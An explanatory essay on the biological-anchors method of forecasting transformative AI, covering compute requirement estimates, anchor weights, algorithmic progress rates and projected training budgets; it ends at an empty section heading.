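# Forecasting transformative AI from the gap between required and available compute

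## What the method asks and what it measures

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. One way to forecast its arrival is to ask by what year a developer could afford to train it. Current AI systems get their abilities through training, which requires computation that costs money. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and how much a developer could buy in each future year, then calculate the probability that the developer could buy enough in that year.

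Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built the standard version of this calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes it as the landmark forecast of AI timelines of the early 2020s. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated the required computation from biological quantities, such as the processing a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and compared it with a projection of how much computation developers could afford. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

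Those percentages concern when the computation would be affordable, not when TAI would arrive. The two are easy to confuse, and Epoch AI's own table labels its columns "P(TAI)". Rose Hadshar, in a post for the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the model more exactly, as giving the probability that the necessary computation would be attainable in a given year. Cotra told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that she used affordability as a proxy. TAI could arrive sooner if there were a cheaper way to build it, or later if developers could afford the computation but lacked the data. The link between the two dates was itself disputed. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which defends the report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that much of his criticism rests on a misreading of how the report's compute estimates bear on overall timelines.

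In the interview with Filan, Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of roughly every twenty-five. The definition deliberately leaves open what the software looks like, and she concedes that this makes it less concrete. The report therefore estimates the compute needed to train something more specific, a "transformative model", which is one trained model that would bring about such a change if many copies of it worked across the economy. It need not match people at everything. Cotra pictures something close to a virtual remote worker, better than humans at some tasks and with gaps in others.

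### Training runs and how to count them

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, contrasts training a model with ordinary programming, in which a programmer writes explicit instructions. To train a model, a developer starts with a neural network in a random state and feeds it examples, such as a million photographs labeled "dog" or "cat". After each example, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal connections to make a correct answer more likely on similar pictures. This works without anyone knowing how to describe a cat, but it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A training run is one such process from start to finish.

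The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to Epoch AI, Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. A computer running steadily at 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, would need about 79 years to train PaLM.

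Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOM. The highest of Cotra's estimates for a transformative model is around 10^41 FLOP, nearly 17 OOM above PaLM. The scale is useful here mainly because it turns multiplication into addition. A tenfold rise in spending (one OOM) and a hundredfold fall in the price of computation (two OOM) together give three OOM more computation.

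A FLOP count doesn't measure how well a developer uses the compute. Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic, and algorithmic efficiency measures this gain. Cotra relied on a study of image-recognition systems that, according to Epoch AI, found a 44-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2018, so a 2018 run could match a 2012 result with about one forty-fourth of the FLOP, a saving of 1.6 OOM. For language models, the gains come from many separate inventions, and Barnett (2025) catalogs 36 of them in the training of two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

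Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth by multiplying the physical FLOP of a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) projects that frontier models of the late 2020s or early 2030s will use about 1,000 times the physical computation that went into GPT-4, but about a million times the effective compute. In this projection, better algorithms contribute the remaining factor of 1,000.

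### The comparison behind the forecast

The forecast follows the same logic as a family saving for a new roof without knowing what it will cost. Based on what their neighbors paid, they estimate a 10% chance that $8,000 will be enough, a 50% chance that $12,000 will be enough, and a 90% chance that $20,000 will be enough. This spread of possible costs and their probabilities is called a distribution. Its median is $12,000, because the true cost is equally likely to be above or below that figure. Each of the three percentages is a cumulative probability, because it covers every cost up to the stated amount.

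The family saves $4,000 a year. After two years they have $8,000 and a 10% chance of being able to pay. The chance rises to 50% after three years and 90% after five. Their uncertainty about the price has become uncertainty about the date, with a median of three years. The calculation uses a point estimate (a single value) for their savings rate, although that is uncertain too, so it leaves out the possibility that a pay rise or a lost job would move the date.

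For the roof, read a transformative model. The requirement is the FLOP that training it would take with the algorithms of a stated year. The budget is the FLOP that a developer could buy for one training run in that year. The core of the method is then one sentence: the probability for year Y is the probability that the requirement in Y is no larger than the budget in Y. As a formula:

**P(Y) = Pr[ requirement(Y) ≤ budget(Y) ]**

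P(Y), an exceedance probability, is the chance that the budget in year Y matches or exceeds the requirement. For a fixed budget, it equals the cumulative probability of the requirement up to that amount, like the family's 50% at $12,000. As long as budgets grow and requirements shrink, a model that is within budget in 2040 will still be within budget in 2041. P(Y) therefore never falls, and it gives the chance that the budget has reached the requirement by year Y. The median year is the first year in which P(Y) reaches 50%. If each year has a single known budget, this is the year in which the budget reaches the median requirement.

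Four inputs go into the two sides:

requirement(Y) = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020

budget(Y) = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

The requirement with 2020 algorithms is by far the hardest to estimate, and most of Cotra's report deals with it. It is the amount of compute researchers would need to build a transformative model with the methods available in 2020. Cotra's estimate is a distribution that spans about 22 OOM, a factor of 10^22. Algorithmic progress then lowers the requirement each year. A forecaster can equally well treat this progress as growth in effective compute instead, but doing both would count the same improvement twice.

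The compute budget depends on the price of compute and the willingness to spend. These are worth tracking separately, even though only the number of FLOP matters in the end, because they have different causes and will run into different limits. Chip technology governs the price, while the finances of companies and governments govern the spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* notes that over the preceding decade, spending on machine-learning compute grew much faster than Moore's Law, the long-running trend of chips packing in more transistors for the same money. Cotra gives a single value for the budget in each year, so nearly all the spread in her dates comes from the requirement.

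The gap is the distance in OOM between the median requirement and the budget in a given year. Karnofsky gives a rough idea of its size when the forecast began. He estimates that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks, at 2021 prices and with 2021 methods, would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. In the projections, developers can eventually spend a trillion dollars or more on large models. A trillion dollars is a millionth of the estimated cost, so cheaper hardware and better algorithms would have to close the other six OOM, and the date depends on how fast they do it. Forecasters often state that speed as a halving time, the number of years it takes for the price of compute, or the compute needed for a fixed result, to fall by half. Each such halving closes 0.3 OOM of the gap, as does each doubling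 of the budget in dollars.

### Where the 2020 report came from

Forecasts of this general type are older than deep learning. Cotra traces them to the 1990s and to writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, who estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of computers, and expected human-level AI once a machine as powerful as a brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. In the conversation with Filan, Cotra objects that these forecasts counted the compute needed to run a brain's software but left out the compute needed to find that software. Training is the search for it, and can take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the finished program. Cotra presents her report as the first thorough public treatment of the compute needed for training.

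She also wanted to make the case for a middle position in a polarized debate. As she described it, some people thought that brain-sized computers were nearly affordable and TAI could arrive any day, while others thought that deep learning would never produce TAI and that it was about seventy years away. Estimating how much compute the search would take gave reasons for dates in between.

For its grants, Open Philanthropy most needed to know whether TAI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within ten to twenty years. Karnofsky had already written in 2016 that the chance within twenty years was at least 10%, which is how 2036 became a reference date. If that held up, the foundation would put more money into AI risk relative to its other causes. It could also make narrower bets, because it would have a fair idea of which institutions and kinds of model would be involved.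 Cotra says that if the plausible window had been forty to eighty years away, slower and broader projects, such as work with high-school students, would have looked better. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives her 2020 conclusions from the exercise as roughly 15% for TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The 15% figure cleared the threshold, and it arguably mattered more for grant decisions than the widely quoted median.

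Cotra worked on the report from about May 2019 to July 2020. It grew out of conversations with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, though she warns readers not to assume it represents either man's views. She posted it as a draft on the forum LessWrong on September 18, 2020. In the post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to circulate the report's graphics widely, since the conclusions did not represent the foundation's institutional view and might contain errors. She added that most of her effort had gone into the structure of the framework and that many of the numbers were still in flux, which is a reason to judge the four-input structure separately from the values she put into it. Readers can easily do this by entering their own values in the accompanying spreadsheet. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding,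 not pinpointing, AI timelines*, similarly values the method as a way to set limits on the plausible dates.

### Why compute is the yardstick

AI development also needs data, researchers and ideas, but the method forecasts compute partly because it is convenient to measure. Epoch AI points out that FLOP are easy to count, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit. The more important argument is that compute is the scarcest input. Many of the network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to train them. Work on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, also suggested that more compute would keep bringing predictable improvement.

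Epoch AI also notes that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, compared with the 44-fold gain in algorithms since 2012. This is weaker evidence that compute is the bottleneck than it looks, because the 44-fold figure comes from image recognition alone and covers a shorter period, and a quantity can grow quickly without being the bottleneck.

Another argument is based on brute force. Training one very large model resembles the way developers already produce their best systems and requires little further ingenuity. If this would work at all, the year in which it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on the date of TAI, since a cleverer approach could only bring the date forward. The limit depends heavily on that condition. Karnofsky notes that the forecast could be too early because it assumes computing power is the bottleneck, while a developer must also hire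 researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, find a way to give a model a huge number of attempts at tasks such as scientific research.

Compute and algorithms may not be fully separate inputs, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a shortage of hardware also stalled algorithmic progress, multiplying two independent trends would misstate both. In Barnett's catalog of innovations, the compute used to develop those that required significant resources doubled each year, which suggests some dependence. Yet he concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if they were as strict as the total compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given that evidence, treating the two trends as separate is an acceptable simplification.

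## How much compute would be required

Cotra first estimated the compute required with 2020 algorithms, then assumed a rate at which better algorithms would lower it. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she used the human brain as a reference point. Epoch AI later derived an estimate from scaling laws instead of biology.

### From the brain to a training run

The main way to estimate the required compute starts from the brain's processing speed. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so this speed is expressed as the FLOP/s a computer would need to match what a brain can do. Open Philanthropy had studied this in a separate report, whose author consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. Cotra drew on that work and treated values from about 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s as plausible, with a median of 10^15.

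Cotra chose a median of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for the transformative model, ten times the figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person would in one second, or three or four words for a language model. The factor of ten allows for human engineering being less efficient than biology. In an informal comparison, Paul Christiano found that machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. On the other hand, the model needs only skills that are useful in a modern economy, while a human brain also needs skills for surviving in the wild. As a rough check, this measure of size puts the AI systems of 2020 somewhat above bees and well below mice, which Cotra thought was not obviously wrong.

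The next quantity is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths that training sets. In common network designs, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. A model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. For comparison, people speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second, and a synapse in the brain fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Together, these ranges imply that a model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. She favored the lower half of the range because developers would try to limit the number of parameters to reduce the data needed for training.

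Cotra assumed that the number of training examples a network needs grows as a power of its number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. The exponent was uncertain, since theory suggested 1 and experiments had produced values from 0.37 to 1.39 depending on the setting. At the median, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need roughly 10^13 examples.

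The compute for the training run is then a product of three factors:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples**

The middle factor is called the effective horizon. With the medians above, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP per second of horizon. A larger model needs more training compute both because it does more arithmetic each second and because it needs more examples. Cotra estimates that each additional OOM of model size adds about two OOM of training compute. Three OOM of uncertainty about the brain therefore becomes five or six OOM of uncertainty about training compute, before counting any uncertainty about the horizon.

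Cotra also applied the formula to a smaller case, training a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. She set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds, because people need hours of play to get good at a new game. Training on about 6 × 10^10 examples would then take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. That price would explain why nobody had done it, since the skill has little commercial value.

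### The effective horizon

The effective horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. One word is enough for a model that predicts the next word, and one sentence is enough for a model that answers true-or-false questions about sentences. At the other extreme, a model might spend several subjective years writing a novel before a human reader gives it any feedback, and all the computation from those years would go into a single training example.

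Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly AI systems learn. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players practice for a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading. A model that could take over a wide range of jobs, or do the hardest parts of scientific research, would have to learn new things about as efficiently as a human. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning procedure by hand. She expected them to use meta-learning instead, in which a slow training process produces a model with its own, faster way of learning. Humans probably got their way of learning from natural selection, which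 worked over generations lasting months or years. If it takes a generation to see which of two animals learns better, training such a model might need feedback over similar periods.

Developers can shorten the horizon by training a model to imitate experts, by rewarding it for each step that a human judge approves of without waiting for the final outcome, or by training short steps of reasoning and chaining them together. Some tasks also depend less on long-horizon skill than they seem to. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent short-range tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

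A transformative task would involve many skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mix. If 1% of the examples take a year each, the average is at least three and a half days, however short the others are. Cotra also tried a formula in which a fixed fraction of the examples goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 0.8, and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 0.2. She had no data for choosing between these values, and found that much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to came from different intuitions about the mix.

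Cotra divided the range into three bands of three OOM each. The short band runs from 1 second to 17 minutes, the medium band from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long band from 12 days to 32 years. Within a band, each OOM is equally likely, so the medians are 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. Multiplying these medians, in seconds, by 10^29 gives roughly 3 × 10^30, 3 × 10^33 and 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Cotra's own compute medians are higher, at 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. She combined whole distributions instead of multiplying medians, and her results imply a data requirement closer to 10^14 examples than to 10^13.

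Evidence since 2020 bears on the horizon only indirectly. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has found that these systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and an increasing share of those that take hours. Astral Codex Ten concludes that a horizon of seconds is ruled out, since models have passed that point without becoming transformative. It also considers a horizon of years unlikely, because most human projects are shorter or can be split up. But the length of a task is different from the horizon used in training. A model may learn to do an hour's work mainly by predicting one word at a time, in which case its success would be evidence for short horizons. No one has trained a model at the scale that the short-horizon estimate calls for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably above 10^26 FLOP, which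 is up to five OOM below the short-horizon median. Better algorithms have closed some of that gap, but how much is still disputed.

### Six anchors and their weights

Each of the three horizon bands gives one anchor. Cotra added three more, based on a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution.

The lifetime anchor estimates training compute from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, only ten times the amount used to train AlphaStar. Cotra considered this far too low and raised it by about three OOM. AI systems already train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and babies may be born with a grasp of faces, language or physics that a model would have to acquire. Christiano's comparison also suggested that artifacts cost 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture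 than their natural counterparts. The adjusted median is 10^27 FLOP, or 10^28 after correcting for amounts of compute that developers have already tried.

The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animal nervous systems since they first appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s. The product is 10^41 FLOP. This leaves out the environment, which a literal simulation of evolution would also have to include, possibly adding many orders of magnitude. Engineers, however, could run a much less wasteful search. Natural populations grew as large as their habitats allowed, and luck often decided which animals survived. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than a single second of evolutionary history. If evolution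 were the right comparison, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny early jellyfish.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a long horizon but changes the number of parameters. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, so the model would need only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than on the main route. The idea is that natural selection searched among compact genomes that coded for large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra doubted that they could soon design anything so compact, and her video-game example gives a reason. Mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same size. If that many parameters were enough, training a model to learn new games would have cost a little over $2 million in 2020 instead of $200 million, and somebody would probably have done it. She found genome size more plausible as a guide to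 how much of an ordinary network's training data must have a long horizon.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, raised by about 3 OOM | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-based model, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome, 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
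| Medium horizon | Brain-based model, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-based model, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The weights are judgments about which anchor best describes the smallest amount of compute that would work. Cotra started with the largest anchor, evolution, and gave about a 90% probability that this much compute or less would be enough. For the long-horizon anchor, she put the same probability at about 80%. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as the default because it needs no shortcuts, but thought shortcuts would most likely cut two or three OOM from it, so she gave the medium-horizon anchor the largest weight. She accepted that others could defend very different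 numbers, such as one-third instead of 80%. For the 10% of cases in which no anchor is high enough, she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century. Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, the reverse of the figures in Cotra's text.

The overall distribution is a mixture of the anchors' distributions. Each sample comes from picking an anchor at random, with the probabilities given in the table, and then drawing an amount of compute from that anchor's distribution. An extreme anchor therefore counts only for its share of the probability. A weighted average of the medians would instead be about 10^40 FLOP, because one-tenth of the largest median, 10^41, is far greater than all the other terms combined.

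If each anchor were reduced to its median, the probability that a given amount of compute is enough would rise in steps: 5% at 10^28 FLOP, 25% at 10^31, 35% at 3 × 10^33, 65% at 3 × 10^34, 80% at 10^38 and 90% at 10^41. It would pass 50% at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon anchor. The anchors' full distributions overlap, so the actual curve is smooth.

The anchors' medians span 13 OOM, and each anchor has its own spread. Cotra gave the lifetime and evolution anchors distributions with a standard deviation of about five OOM. The lifetime distribution has a long tail toward higher amounts of compute, and the evolution distribution has a long tail toward lower amounts. Each horizon anchor includes three OOM of uncertainty about the horizon, in addition to uncertainty about model size and data. The mixture spans more than 20 OOM, from just above 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for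 AlphaStar, to well beyond 10^41.

The median of this wide distribution hardly depends on the more exotic anchors. Astral Codex Ten points out that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, because the low and high anchors cancel out. But removing the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would reduce the chance of an unusually low requirement, and so of an early date, because most of that chance comes from them.

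### How better algorithms lower the requirement

These amounts assume the algorithms of 2020. To project them forward, Cotra needed a rate of algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on of the model's four main ones. Her main source, according to her explanation quoted in Astral Codex Ten, was the image recognition study by Hernandez and Brown (2020) mentioned above. They trained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The compute needed for this had halved about every 16 months.

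Two other pieces of evidence pointed to similar or slower rates. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimization problems had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) covered a wider range of problems, and Christiano interpreted its results as showing halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra then chose slower rates than the ImageNet figure, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, so any savings would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also depend on several abilities, such as vision, language and movement, each needing its own improvements. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that some readers would adjust in the opposite direction.

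The result was a halving time for each anchor, together with a cap on the total improvement by 2100:

| Anchor | Halving time | Fall per year at first | Cap on total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 0.09 OOM | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 0.10 OOM | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 3 years | 0.10 OOM | 3 OOM |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 0.15 OOM | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 0.15 OOM | 4 OOM |
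| Evolution | 2 years | 0.15 OOM | 5 OOM |

The anchors that require more compute have higher caps on progress because a harder problem presumably leaves more room for improvement. Progress starts at roughly the stated rate and levels off as it approaches the cap. Without that slowdown, the compute requirement would reach its floor between about 2040 and the early 2050s.

The requirement in any future year is thus a distribution, but all its width comes from the requirement in 2020. The rate of algorithmic progress is a fixed number for each anchor. This is clear from the spreadsheet that accompanies the report, which has a single cell per anchor for the halving time and another for the cap, and imports the 2020 distribution from a separate sheet. For each anchor the calculation amounts to:

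**log10 requirement(Y) = log10 requirement(2020) − OOM saved by year Y**

The compute requirement falls by the same number of orders of magnitude (OOM) whatever its 2020 value, so the distribution shifts toward lower compute without becoming wider or narrower. For the medium-horizon anchor, ten years at 0.15 OOM a year lowers every value by 1.5 OOM. The median falls from 3 × 10^34 to about 10^33 FLOP, and a much lower value of 10^32 falls to about 3 × 10^30.

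The anchors' compute requirements fall at different rates, which changes the shape of the mixture. By 2100, the evolution median falls from 10^41 to 10^36 and the lifetime median from 10^28 to 10^26, narrowing the distance between them from 13 orders of magnitude to 10. The mixture contains three halving times, but each is tied to particular anchors. A draw that picks the lifetime anchor always gets the slowest progress, and no draw combines a given anchor with unexpectedly fast or slow algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, considers the model overconfident partly for this reason.

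### Measured rates of progress

Most later measurements show faster progress than the forecast assumed, though by widely varying amounts. The usual historical reference is Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied how well language models predict text. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they found that efficiency doubled every eight months, or rose 2.83-fold a year, for a total gain of 22,000-fold. Forecasters usually round the rate to threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the uncertainty around the 2024 result as roughly twofold to sixfold.

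Text prediction captures only part of what people want from a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single capability scale and relates a model's position on that scale to its training compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no decline to fiftyfold. As a check, the study also compares models directly. It looks for later models that reach an earlier model's capability with less compute, and it measures how much capability rises over time among models with similar training compute. The  second comparison gives increases of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the study's scale, with a median of about 0.4.

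Such comparisons are fragile because they can turn a small difference in release dates into an enormous annual rate. If a model appears one month after its rival and needs a fifth of the compute, simple extrapolation gives a factor of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million, a figure the study itself warns about.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model. Scher (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that this compute falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions a well-known example, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute.

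| What is compared | Fall in required compute per year | In OOM per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the 2020 forecast | 1.2 to 1.4-fold | 0.09 to 0.15 | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.23 | 16 months |
| Text prediction (2024 estimate) | 2.8-fold | 0.45 | 8 months |
| Capability across many tests (2025 estimate) | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 0.8 (range 0 to 1.7) | about 5 months |
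| Catching up with an earlier model (2025 estimate) | 16 to 60-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 | 2 to 3 months |

Astral Codex Ten attributes the forecast's low rate of progress to its use of ImageNet, arguing that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements there and that progress on harder tasks can be ten times as fast. The choice of ImageNet accounts for most of the error, but Cotra also assumed slower progress than the ImageNet rate. For the anchors with a two-year halving time, she assumed 0.15 OOM a year, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet and 0.48 for a threefold yearly gain. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about a quarter of the shortfall from the threefold rate for these anchors, and a third or slightly more for the slower ones.

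The estimates also differ in what they count as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical analysis of large language models (LLMs), separates several kinds of improvement that a single efficiency figure combines. Some are adjustments for particular chips or model sizes. Developers have to keep making these as the chips and models change, but the gains from each round are limited, so they don't compound indefinitely. Others come from better data, including material written by paid experts and distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one. A third kind, such as training a model on human feedback, gives it new abilities and is hard to express as saved compute. Broad tests of capability capture much of this progress that text prediction misses, so estimates based on them give a higher rate of progress.

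Distillation is also a reason to doubt that catch-up rates apply to TAI. A developer who is catching up can learn from a model that already has the capability, sometimes by training directly on its output, but the developer of the first transformative model will have no such model to learn from.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the separate possibility that a yearly rate is the wrong way to measure algorithmic progress. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which underlies current language models, and they later began to train models of a given size on more data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year in this period, so the savings grew too, and in a study that considers only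 dates, this growth would look like the result of a steady stream of new ideas. The evidence is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments.

If the finding holds, better algorithms help more in larger training runs. The forecast leaves out this link between algorithmic progress and compute, because it divides the compute requirement by a gain that depends only on the year. The gain could be larger than measured for a transformative model, which would need far more compute than existing models, and it would grow more slowly if training runs stopped growing. Barnett examined a different link, whether researchers need large amounts of compute to invent better algorithms, and found that they mostly don't.

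More recent work has not settled the question. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, still gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over five years, the lower figure reduces the requirement by 2.4 orders of magnitude and the higher one by 8.9.

The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the anchors. If required compute had fallen sixtyfold a year for five years, the medium-horizon median would have dropped from 3 × 10^34 to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs have already used more than that, and none of the resulting models has had an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either the anchor is too low or the savings on existing capabilities don't fully carry over to a transformative one. A threefold annual reduction avoids this conflict and is based on a long record, so it is the more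 defensible central value for this model, though the uncertainty in both directions is wide.

A rate of threefold a year would also reach the caps quickly, using up two OOM in about four years and five OOM in about ten. The 22,000-fold gain in text prediction is 4.3 OOM, more than the forecast's cap for the long-horizon anchor over the rest of the century, though that gain began when the field was young and easy improvements were plentiful. Anyone who enters a faster rate in the spreadsheet therefore also has to reconsider the caps, because otherwise the requirement just reaches the same floor sooner.

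## How much compute would be available

Cotra gave both factors of the compute budget, dollars spent and FLOP per dollar, a value for 2025, a rate of growth and a cap, with all amounts in 2020 dollars:

| Factor | Value in 2025 | Growth | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows 3% a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |

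The logarithm of each factor follows a logistic curve. Each factor grows by a nearly constant percentage at first, then slows until it levels off at the cap. At the starting rates, spending adds 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year to the budget and cheaper compute adds 0.12, so the budget grows by 0.27 OOM, or about 1.9-fold, each year.

### How much a developer would spend

In 2020, the most expensive training run in a published paper was AlphaStar's, at roughly $1 million. Cotra guessed that companies had already spent $2 million to $8 million on unpublished runs, and that the largest run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. She expected the cost to reach $1 billion by 2025, which is ten doublings from AlphaStar's cost, or one every six months. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasons. She thought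 this matched the recent growth in spending and that companies like Google could afford it. She also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to fund runs of a few hundred million dollars before those runs earned much revenue.

The figure was still aggressive. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, a $1 billion run means a $10 billion project, and Google's research and development budget at the time was about $26 billion a year. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely.

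For later years, she started from how much money a company could raise if it expected to train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and a company worth about $1 trillion might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that by 2040 one company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

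Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means spending doubles every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. Spending that doubles every two years reaches $181 billion in 2040, while the 2.5 years that Hadshar lists as Cotra's value gives $64 billion.

The cap is based on the largest technology projects in American history. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, or 0.3% a year, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years, or 0.9% a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* puts peak annual spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy.

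Cotra expected TAI to be more valuable than either project, economically and strategically. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, she therefore allowed spending of up to 1% of GDP a year for up to five years. The whole project could then cost up to 5% of a year's GDP, about 40% more than Apollo. If the final training run accounts for a fifth of that total, it costs 1% of a year's GDP, which is the cap in the model. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra assumed would keep growing at about the average US rate of recent decades.

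### How much compute a dollar would buy

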